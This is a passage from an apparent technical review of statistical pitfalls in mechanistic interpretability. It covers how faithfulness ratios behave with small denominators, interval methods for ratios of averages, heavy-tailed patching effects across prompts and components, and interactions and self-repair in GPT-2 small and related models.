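They explain the pattern with what they call selective contribution scaling. CEAP assigns each edge a contribution to the model's effect on a prompt. These contributions add up to $Q_G$ across any set of edges that together carry all the information to the output, so a prompt with a larger $Q_G$ must have larger contributions overall. Most of the increase comes from the highest-ranked edges, while the many low-ranked edges contribute about as much as they do on prompts with a small $Q_G$. The low-ranked edges therefore account for a larger share of the total when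 $Q_G$ is small. A circuit of fixed size leaves those edges out, so it misses a larger share of the effect on those prompts.

For example, suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 0.90 on one prompt and 0.084 on a second, while the edges outside it contribute −0.08 on both. The full model's effects are then 0.82 and 0.004. The circuit's effect differs from the full model's by 0.08 on both prompts, but dividing by the full model's effect gives an unfaithfulness of about 0.1 on the first and 20 on the second.

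Unfaithfulness could not exceed 1 if all contributions had the same sign and simply added, because the omitted edges could not account for more than the whole effect. Wu and colleagues measure the shares with absolute values, which ignore cancellation. Their mechanism explains why unfaithfulness gets worse as the model's effect shrinks, but a score of 20 also requires contributions that nearly cancel, or edges that interact so that their effects do not simply add.

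### Whether the variation is benign

Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts "largely benign", which is convincing for the most extreme scores. We can learn almost nothing about the circuit from a prompt with a score of 30,000%, because the model had almost no effect for the circuit to reproduce.

Small denominators do not explain the wide interquartile range on IOI, because that range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of scores. Under the normal approximation used above, only about 1.5% of IOI prompts have a logit difference within 0.5 of zero, which is far too few to move the quartiles much.

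The middle half of the prompts would have logit differences between about 2.6 and 4.5, none close to zero. Suppose a circuit produced a logit difference of 3.1 on every prompt, whatever the full model did. Its ratio of averages would be 87%, the published figure, and its per-prompt scores would have an interquartile range of about 52%. So a range of 50% is about what we would expect from a circuit that gets the average right but does not track the differences between prompts at all. The real circuit may track some of these differences and make other errors instead, but either way the errors are on prompts where the model has a clear preference.

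Other results from Miller and colleagues also suggest real differences between prompts. Faithfulness was systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. This held even when they averaged before dividing, which gives prompts with tiny denominators almost no weight. They also tested a circuit for completing Python documentation in a small attention-only model, using the probability of the right answer as the metric. This metric has no denominator, but it also varied widely between prompts. Some of the variation may come from templates, since Wu and colleagues found that different templates activate different circuits.

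An extreme percentage can also reflect a real failure. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looked for circuits that explain Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answer to a single multiple-choice exam question. Its metric was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. One circuit had a faithfulness of 2.15, mostly because the clean and corrupted prompts differed by only 0.12 on this metric. The circuit's score was within 0.14 of the full model's. Another circuit, with a faithfulness of −1.57 and a denominator of 0.43, failed badly. The full model scored 0.96, but the circuit scored −0.13, which means it gave the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong one.

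Small denominators may also be more common outside template tasks. On exam questions, Wu and Barez found that faithfulness varied widely with circuit size and was often above 1 or below 0. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation, selective contribution scaling, only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with three template tasks. Rai and colleagues already look for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 50 times the size of Pythia-160M, but nobody has shown that the explanation holds in that model.

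### Ratios of averages and their intervals

The simplest remedy is to average before dividing. Wu and colleagues recommend this partly because circuit-finding methods also average over prompts when they score edges, and partly because it is more forgiving where the model's effect is small. With $\bar N$ and $\bar D$ for the average effects of the circuit and the full model over *n* prompts, the estimate is $\hat\Phi = \bar N/\bar D$. The delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate, gives a standard error of

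$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Phi) \approx \frac{1}{|\bar D|}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of $N_i - \hat\Phi D_i$ across prompts. If *s* were 1 logit on IOI, 500 prompts would give a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points.

The delta method's approximation fails if the average denominator is close to zero. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, simulated denominators with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. The delta method's 95% intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time only with more than 300,000 observations. Bootstrap intervals did better when the mean denominator was small, but they too are reliable only when that mean is large relative to its standard error.

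Fieller's method handles this case. It keeps every value ρ for which $\bar N-\rho\bar D$ is statistically compatible with zero:

$$|\bar N-\rho\bar D| \le 1.96\,\frac{s_\rho}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_\rho$ is the standard deviation of $N_i-\rho D_i$. If $\bar D$ differs significantly from zero, the result is an ordinary interval. If not, the method rules out only a limited range of values, or none at all. This looks useless, but it is the correct answer when the data cannot exclude a denominator of zero. Franz cites a proof that any method which always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In one published data set that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the other methods all put it below 10.

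Franz's rule of thumb is that the delta method is safe when $\bar D$ is more than three standard errors from zero. On IOI with 500 prompts, $\bar D$ is about 55 standard errors from zero, so the delta method is adequate. It may not be adequate for a task the model barely performs, where $\bar D$ can be close to zero. Rai and colleagues found a noise floor of about 122 percentage points when their denominator was close to zero.

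Averaging the percentages after trimming outliers is a poor substitute. In Franz's simulations with normal data, trimming a quarter of the values made the average ratio more stable but left it biased. Larger samples made the intervals worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With 500 observations, the intervals were accurate only if the denominator's standard deviation was below 3% of its mean, and on IOI it is about 40%.

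Averaging ratios is justified if the denominators stay away from zero and the numerator's scatter grows in proportion to the denominator. Wu and colleagues' gaps grow with the model's effect, but not in proportion to it, since unfaithfulness rises as the effect shrinks.

### Unnormalised gaps and minimum denominators

A ratio of averages can have a narrow interval even when large errors cancel, as in the three-prompt example. Measuring the unnormalised distance between the model's score and the circuit's avoids this problem. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as the average of this distance, either absolute or squared, so lower is better. The absolute distance cannot exceed the metric's range, but squaring it gives large gaps more weight.

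The average absolute gap has no common scale across tasks. A gap of 0.5 logits is small on IOI but large on a task where the mean logit difference is 0.6. Dividing the average absolute gap by the average size of the model's effect gives a common scale without dividing prompt by prompt. In the three-prompt example, the result is 20%, while the ratio of averages makes the circuit look perfect.

A minimum-denominator rule keeps percentages for individual prompts, so researchers can compare them. It also makes inference easier. Derumigny and colleagues show that if every denominator is above a known positive bound and the variances are bounded too, intervals for the ratio of averages can have guaranteed coverage at any sample size and confidence level. However, the average then describes only prompts on which the model clearly shows the behaviour. This may be what the researcher wants, but the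 cut-off is arbitrary, so papers should report how many prompts it removes and whether another cut-off changes the result. Researchers also need to choose the cut-off by looking only at the denominators, because dropping prompts whose percentages look odd would also remove the circuit's real failures.

Wu and Barez instead limit the score itself by subtracting unfaithfulness from one and setting negative results to zero, so no prompt can dominate the average. But their circuits that missed by 0.14 and by 1.09 both score zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, keeps negative scores because they show that an intervention pushed the model below its corrupted baseline. Reporting the unnormalised gap next to either score would distinguish the 0.14 miss from the 1.09 miss.

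## How widely measured effects spread across prompts and components

Small denominators can give a percentage a heavy tail even if the underlying effects have none. Whether the effects themselves are heavy-tailed has to be measured, and two kinds of spread are easy to confuse. In the table with a row for each prompt pair and a column for each component, the numbers in one column show how that component's effect varies across prompts, while the column averages show how effects vary across components. The number of prompts a researcher needs to estimate a component's average depends on the spread within its column, not the spread across components.

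If each head had exactly the same effect on every prompt, one prompt would be enough to measure every head's average effect, even if a few heads had effects a hundred times larger than the rest. But if all heads had nearly the same true average, and each head's average came from one prompt in 500, ranking the heads using a sample of 500 prompts would give an almost random order.

Pooling the whole table into one histogram can produce a heavy tail even when no single component has one. For example, 100 heads might have effects normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits for 95 of them and 2 logits for the other five. Each head's excess kurtosis is then zero, but the pooled values have an excess kurtosis of about 52.

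### One component across many prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt pair, for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. They summarise each edge by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across prompts divided by the size of the mean. This coefficient was often close to 0.5 for exact effects but often exceeded 1 for EAP scores, which they attribute to noise from the gradient approximation. However, EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. Their coefficient was higher because their mean was smaller by a greater proportion.

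We cannot infer the shape of a tail from either figure. For example, three edges could each have a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 but have different tails. The first has an effect of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, so no prompt is more than one standard deviation from the mean. The second has normally distributed effects. The third has an effect of 0.98 on almost every prompt and 12.2 on one prompt in 500, which is 22 standard deviations above the mean. The coefficient also grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. An edge with an effect of 0.5 on slightly more than half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest has a huge coefficient but no extreme effects.

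The coefficient does, however, limit how much of a sample average can come from a few prompts. Let *m* be the sample mean, *s* the standard deviation and *c* the coefficient of variation, and take the fraction *q* of prompts with the largest effects. If these prompts average *d* above the overall mean, the others must average *dq*/(1 − *q*) below it. Those two gaps alone produce a variance of $d^2q/(1-q)$, so *d* cannot exceed $s\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. The top prompts therefore contribute at most this share of the total:

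$$\frac{q(m+d)}{m} \le q + c\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

When *c* = 0.5, the top 1% of prompts can account for at most 6% of the average, and when *c* = 1, at most 11%. The specialist head from earlier, which has an effect of −6 on one prompt in twenty, has a *c* of about 4.4. At that value the top 5% of prompts can account for up to 100% of the average, and for this head they account for all of it.

So a few extreme prompts cannot have dominated the average for a typical edge in this experiment. But some edges may have much larger coefficients, and the sample may have missed rare prompts with very large effects. Méloux and colleagues don't report kurtosis, percentiles or largest values, which would help settle this.

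Exact patching of attention heads gives similar results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by an average of 4.75, with a 95% interval of ±0.14. Since the half-width of the interval is $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, this implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 across prompts and a coefficient of variation of 0.48. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 ± 0.08, which implies a standard deviation of 1.3 and a coefficient of variation of 0.9. Both results are for groups of heads, and the effect of a single head may vary more.

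Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report how many prompts show the effect, which circuit papers rarely do. Replacing all 144 heads did less damage on average than replacing the 26 in the circuit, and it did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. A handful of extreme prompts could have produced the difference between the averages, but they could not have produced the same result on 860 pairs.

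### The tails of whole-circuit divergence

The most detailed published data on tails concern whole circuits. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Python docstring completion. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from a corrupted prompt and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs.

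They then repeated the test on a million pairs matched as in the original datasets. Matched IOI pairs differ only in the names, while mixed pairs can also differ in the place and the object. The table shows the mean divergence and the 99.99th percentile, the latter in standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution that percentile is 3.72.

| Circuit | Mean, mixed pairs | 99.99th percentile, mixed pairs | Mean, matched pairs | 99.99th percentile, matched pairs |
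|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 4.17 | 0.59 | 8.92 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 4.61 | 1.38 | 6.37 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 2.71 | 0.08 | 7.45 |

With mixed pairs, the tails are only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's for IOI and docstrings, and thinner for Greater-Than. With matched pairs, the tails are clearly heavier for all three tasks, and the worst IOI pair lies 15.5 standard deviations above the mean.

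Matching the pairs makes the extreme divergences smaller, but they stand out more from the rest. The largest IOI divergence was 14.64 with mixed pairs and 8.83 with matched ones. The circuit did badly on most mixed pairs, so even the largest divergence was not many standard deviations from the rest. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed test by arguing that the published explanation of the IOI circuit does not depend on the place or the object. The matched pairs are more relevant for judging how heavy-tailed patching effects are in practice, because researchers usually patch between prompts that differ only in the feature under study.

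The matched tails are heavy only in the looser sense. An exponential distribution has its 99.99th percentile 8.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the IOI tail is slightly heavier than exponential at that point and the other two are lighter. The raw percentiles also allow a rough estimate of the tail index. Between the 99th and the 99.9th percentile, the probability of a larger value falls by a factor of ten while the IOI divergence grows from 2.49 to 3.85. A power law would need an index of

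$$a = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(3.85/2.49)} \approx 5.3$$

to do the same. Between the 99.9th and the 99.99th percentile, the index is about 7.0. In a true power law it would stay constant, so this tail falls off faster than a power law. The other two circuits give higher indices at both steps, and theirs rise too. None of this resembles the distributions with infinite variance that would make an ordinary average hopeless. The matched IOI data have a coefficient of variation of 0.9, so the worst 1% of pairs can account for at most 10% of the average divergence.

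These estimates need large samples, but a simple upper bound on a percentile needs fewer prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a bound that holds for any tail shape if the pairs are independent. With 1,049 pairs, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Using the sample's 99th percentile to bound the true 95th takes 59 pairs. But using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th, with a 99.9% chance of success, takes more than 31,000 pairs.

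All these figures come from ablating everything outside a circuit at once. The effect of patching one head could have a different tail. If many components contribute to the divergence and their extremes fall on different prompts, combining them will smooth the extremes out, and a single head may have a heavier tail than the full ablation. Interactions between ablated components could instead make the combined tail heavier. Using KL divergence as the metric can also turn moderate logit changes into a longer tail.

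Nobody appears to have published a tail index, kurtosis or histogram across prompts for the patching effects of a single attention head. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, come closest to describing this spread in a more realistic task. They trained small models to turn English requests into database queries, and found that patching results varied significantly even between prompts of the same class. They describe the variation in words and examples but don't measure its tails.

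The appendix of *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports heavy-tailed intervention effects, but it scores each effect by dividing the KL divergence after an intervention by the baseline divergence of the same pair. The baseline is sometimes small, which can make the ratio very large, so these results are not evidence that undivided effects have heavy tails. In one model, Falcon3, the mean score for an intervention was negative although the median was 0.169. For most of the other models, means and robust statistics led to the same qualitative conclusion.

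### A few components with most of the effect

Effects are much more concentrated across components than across prompts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, set each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to zero, one at a time, on a simple copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads picked at random. If 0.029 is the average for all 144 heads, their separate effects add up to about 4.2, and the top five account for roughly half of that. Their share would be smaller if we added absolute values, because some heads have negative effects.

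The same experiment shows that averages can be stable even when effects are concentrated in a few heads. The 95% interval for the top five heads ran from 0.353 to 0.474, which implies a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.31 and a coefficient of variation of 0.75. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found similar concentration when patching one head at a time. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer and a handful in the middle layers had a large one, as we would expect if a small circuit mostly determines the answer.

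Patching in opposite directions can produce quite different distributions of effects across heads. In the IOI experiments of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, restoring the clean output of head 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294, ranking the head twelfth. They attribute the gap to interactions between the head and the rest of the network.

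Effects are most concentrated in sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or latent, is meant to correspond to one recognisable feature of the text. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed one latent at a time and measured the resulting change in the model's next-token distribution using KL divergence. The experiment covered 300 latents from each of nine dictionaries that Google had released for its Gemma models.

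The largest effect was between 33 and 464 times the median effect, depending on the dictionary, and the top 5% of latents accounted for between 36% and 73% of the total. In an exponential distribution, the top 5% of values account for 20% of the total, and the largest of 300 values is typically about nine times the median. The effects are therefore heavy-tailed across latents for practical purposes, but the type of tail can't be determined from these shares. A power law with an index between about 1.1 and 1.5 would produce them, and so would a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation between about 1.3 and 2.3 on the log scale. The mean and variance would be far harder to estimate for the power law than for the log-normal.

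A single latent can determine a comparison between dictionaries. In a sample of 240 latents, removing the largest one changed a variance ratio from 42.1 to 7.2, while the ratio of medians did not change. Noël therefore recommends reporting the whole leave-out curve instead of the mean or the variance ratio. With about 200 latents, the bootstrap interval for the 99th percentile of a control dictionary spanned a factor of 11.3, so it gave little information about the upper tail.

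Noël concludes that the tail comes from a handful of latents and is not a property of the population. This is hard to establish from such data, because a few hundred draws from a heavy-tailed population would also contain a handful of huge values, and removing one of them would change the variance drastically. A heavy-tailed population would explain at least as easily why the pattern recurred in all nine dictionaries.

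### Intervention size and token position

Some of the spread in effects across latents comes from differences in the size of the intervention, because removing a strongly active latent changes the activation more than removing a weakly active one. In Noël's data, the median size of the change was 3.60 for the tenth of latents that fire most rarely and 14.76 for the tenth that fire most often.

Dividing each effect by the size of its intervention reversed one of Noël's conclusions. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with latents of similar frequency in an untrained, random one, using the median of all pairwise ratios between the two groups. With raw KL divergence, the ratio was 0.68 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.96), so the trained latents seemed to matter less than the random ones. After the division, the ratio for the same two groups was 1.69 (interval 1.17 to 2.50).

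The raw effect measures how much removing a latent changes the model's output. The scaled effect divides this by the size of the perturbation to measure how sensitive the output is to a push in the latent's direction, so neither is the correct measure for every purpose. The scaled effect may also still depend on the perturbation's size. KL divergence grows with the square of a small perturbation, so doubling the perturbation still doubles the effect after division.

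A latent fires at many tokens, and its effect depends on where the researcher measures it. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly. Noël measured 200 latents at six tokens each in six dictionaries trained from the same starting point, then split the variance in their effects. Differences between latents accounted for 16.9%, differences between dictionaries for 3.2%, and the combination of latent and dictionary for 12.5%. The remaining 67.4% was variation between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary, but this is a residual, so it includes anything else that varied between those measurements. The estimate also comes from a small run of 96 text sequences, and Noël has since replaced that design for comparing dictionaries because it selected tokens separately for each dictionary.

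Each token has its own context, so this 67.4% is spread across inputs for a single component, and it is four times as large as the spread between latents. Noël could not predict it from the token's position in the text, how strongly the latent fired, or the latent's activation rank, which together explained only 0.5% of it. If a researcher measures each latent at a single token, a latent may rank at the top because that token was unusual, and it might rank much lower at another token.

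## Whether an extreme prompt is an error or a different mechanism

Repeating a patching experiment on the same prompt pair gives the same effect, apart from rounding, so the spread of effects across prompts is not measurement noise. Statisticians developed much of robust statistics for data in which most observations come from the distribution of interest and a few are wrong, perhaps because someone misplaced a decimal point. Giving the wrong values less weight then brings the estimate closer to the truth. But an extreme patching effect is usually the true effect of that patch on that pair, so giving it less weight may remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

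An extreme value can have at least four causes. The code or the prompt may be faulty, the patch may put the model in a state that no real input produces, the prompt may belong to a group that the model handles with a different mechanism, or the component's effect may depend on what other components are doing.

### Faulty numbers and faulty prompts

KL divergence should always be finite for a language model, but Wu and colleagues got infinite values for Pythia-160M because the computer rounded tiny probabilities to zero. One such value makes the average over any number of prompts infinite but hardly changes the median. Robust statistics like the median were designed to handle such errors, but it is better to fix the arithmetic by working with log-probabilities throughout.

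A faulty prompt is harder to notice. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list the ten IOI pairs with the largest divergence between circuit and model, and one of the corrupted prompts begins "Then, Joseph and Joseph went to the garden", which still contains the kind of repetition that corruption is meant to remove. Its divergence is similar to that of its neighbours in the list, so the fault may not be why it is extreme. Their Greater-Than list has ten entries but only seven distinct pairs, because the sample contained duplicates.

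### Patches that no input produces

A patch combines one prompt's activation with the rest of another prompt's computation, and the model may never produce that combination on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which natural activations fill a disc and the patch copies one coordinate. If the disc has radius 1, the points (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie inside it, but copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside.

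A patch that moves activations outside their natural region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But if the patch activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, even a very large effect isn't evidence of how the model normally works.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, has a rule meant to separate the two cases. It fits a Gaussian to each component's ordinary activations and flags a patched activation more than 2 units from the mean, using a distance that allows for the activations' spread and correlations. A flagged patch counts as "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This treats a large effect as a sign of a fault, although an important component should have a large effect. The threshold of 2 also looks far too low, because an ordinary draw from a 64-dimensional Gaussian,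 the size of one head's output in GPT-2 small, lies about 8 units from the mean.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify bad patches. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt and fired only when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that produced the intended answer, distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor predictor of which ones relied on a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, it did worse than guessing in every model, because the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

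A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen clamped later neurons to the ranges they occupy in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much the model's preference for that answer fell. They counted an intervention as suspect if the drop exceeded the model's typical preference. In unmodified models, the test flagged none of the successful full-activation patches and at most 0.8% of successes for other standard interventions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where it flagged up to 32% of successes on subject–verb agreement for optimised interventions that had to avoid the main directions of variation.

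The low rates for standard interventions are some evidence that unnatural states don't explain the extreme effects, but the test misses many such states. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the bad successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen also didn't examine the largest effects separately.

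### What the worst prompts have in common

Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active when romantic items appear. When they grouped all million pairs by object, the pairs with kisses and necklaces again did especially badly, though those with some other objects did badly too.

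The list of ten is weaker evidence than it looks. Its six romantic cases come from only three clean prompts, one of which appears four times. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt has only men's names, so gender could explain the list just as well as romance could. But these are mixed pairs, and among the matched pairs, which differ only in the names, the gender pattern disappeared, while seven of the ten worst still involved a kiss or a necklace. If all eight objects were equally likely to appear in the list, this would happen by chance about one time in 300.

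In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function definition with a parameter called `file`. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was `file`, which does not appear in the clean prompt. Because each corrupted prompt was paired with 1,000 clean ones, one odd corrupted prompt could account for the entire top 0.1% of the million pairs. An extreme tail may therefore contain far fewer independent cases than pairs.

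Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso attribute the extreme results on Greater-Than to the metric. In eight of the ten worst pairs, the clean year ends in 94, which allows only five completions, while the corrupted year ends in 01, which allows almost all of them. Two distributions this different are bound to have a large divergence. This explanation does not apply to the matched pairs, where the corrupted years also end in 01 but the ten worst clean years end in 20 or 80. For the years ending in 20, the full model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 22 and 23. The circuit seems to lack the full model's preference for round numbers, though the divergences are small, at most 0.60.

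### Templates with different circuits

More direct evidence of different mechanisms comes from finding a separate circuit for each prompt. Wu and colleagues did this for 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them.

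A circuit found on one template can favour the wrong verb form on another. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.120 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.224. This is a single example, so we can't infer from it how often such reversals happen.

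Rai and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other or the two may overlap.

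A circuit can score well on average even when the prompts use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. But a single circuit found on the combined data scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, about as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Each task made up half the data. If only a few prompts use a mechanism, averaging may lose part of it.

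A change of wording doesn't always change the mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that prompts that give examples and prompts that give instructions shared, on average, 73% of a task's lexical components, which are attention heads. Wu and colleagues compared edges instead, and two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently. Franco and colleagues found that templates separated more clearly when they described circuits in finer detail. The pattern also varied between models. In Gemma, circuits did not depend consistently on the template and seemed more sensitive to smaller details of the prompt.

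### A mean that describes no prompt

Suppose a component has an effect of 0.2 on 90% of prompts and 3 on the other 10%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.48, and the median is 0.2. The effect is not near 0.48 on any prompt, and the median would still be 0.2 if the effect on the smaller group were 30 or zero.

The mean is still the right statistic for estimating the expected effect on this particular mix of prompts. But researchers usually choose the mix when they write the templates, and both statistics depend on it.

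| Share of prompts with effect 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.88 | 3.00 |

If all the large effects come from one template out of ten, splitting by template describes the effects completely, as 0.2 in nine templates and 3 in the tenth. If a tenth of the prompts in every template have the large effect, each template averages about 0.48, so the split doesn't separate the two groups and the researcher has to find them some other way.

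Sorting prompts by effect size would be circular, because any distribution has a high half and a low half. The effects in this example have a standard deviation of 0.84. A single normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, split at its mean, would still give two groups averaging −0.19 and 1.15.

Rai and colleagues instead clustered prompts by which edges mattered, found a circuit for each cluster, and tested the circuits on held-out prompts. As a control, they repeated this with random groups. In the seven cases where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. Different clusters' circuits clearly explained different variants in four of these seven cases, compared with two for random groups. In the remaining cases, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Clustering can therefore find large differences in mechanism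 but is unreliable for subtle ones.

### Effects that depend on other components

A component can have an extreme effect on one prompt even if its own computation is the same on all of them. Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run measure its effect with the rest of the model in different states. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two an interaction. Writing *M*(*x*) for the component's activation on the clean prompt and *M*(*x′*) for its activation on the corrupted one,

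$$\underbrace{Y(x,M(x))-Y(x,M(x'))}_{\text{loss from corrupting}} = \underbrace{Y(x',M(x))-Y(x',M(x'))}_{\text{gain from restoring}} + \text{INT}.$$

On IOI, head 9.9 has an average effect of 2.575 when everything else is corrupted. When the other heads already have clean information, the interaction cancels 2.281 of that effect, leaving 0.294. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone does almost nothing, because its contribution depends on other heads being active.

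Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how sharply the later layers' response curves. The interaction is therefore zero if that response is linear, and small if the prompts are nearly identical. In GPT-2 small, the two patching directions ranked heads almost identically on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word (rank correlation 0.996). On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

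Interactions could also produce heavy tails without any special group of prompts. The limit contains a product of two distances, and products tend to have heavier tails than their factors. For example, the product of two independent normal variables with mean zero has an excess kurtosis of 6. This is only a suspicion for real models, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues report average interactions but not their distribution across prompts.

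### Apparent self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later ones often seem to compensate, which is known as self-repair. If these backups compensate for a head on all but a few prompts, its measured effect will be large only on those few. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find backups by removing the main circuit and looking for weak components that have become important. It concludes that a component's importance depends on what else remains available.

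Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is being repaired. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At a dose λ of 1, a neuron has its normal activation. At −1, it has its activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component *r* was close to a straight line:

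$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If γ is negative, the component opposes the main signal even in the normal model, and weakening the signal reduces that opposition. A backup that switches on in response to damage should instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

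The IOI results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues partly fit this account. Three backup heads had nearly the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were ablated, so the ablation did not recruit them. But the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Measurements in two states cannot show whether such a head switches on or responds in proportion.

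The dose also explains why the same ablation can be mild on one prompt pair and drastic on another. If the two normal activations have midpoint *m* and differ by Δ, replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2*m*/Δ. With *m* = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the dose is 20, far outside the range where the straight line holds. The dose is another ratio that becomes large when its denominator is small, but a large dose does not necessarily mean a large change in logits, because the dose is measured relative to Δ.

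Apparent repair can arise even when components do not affect one another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that when contributions simply add, patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two prompts, while ablation measures its contribution on one. Suppose two components each contribute −0.6 on one prompt and +0.6 on its partner, and the rest of the model contributes 0.2 on both. The first prompt's score is −1.0. Patching one component from the partner raises the score to 0.2 and flips the answer, but removing the component raises it only to −0.4, which does not. A researcher who expected the two methods to agree might think that the model had compensated for the ablation.

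### Discarding extremes or studying them

The argument for discarding extremes assumes that the researcher wants to describe ordinary behaviour and that extreme effects mostly come from faults or unnatural states. Describing ordinary behaviour is a reasonable aim if the paper states it. The second assumption has little empirical support so far. Liu and Chen's test flagged almost none of the successful standard interventions in unmodified models, and most of the worst IOI prompts are ordinary sentences.

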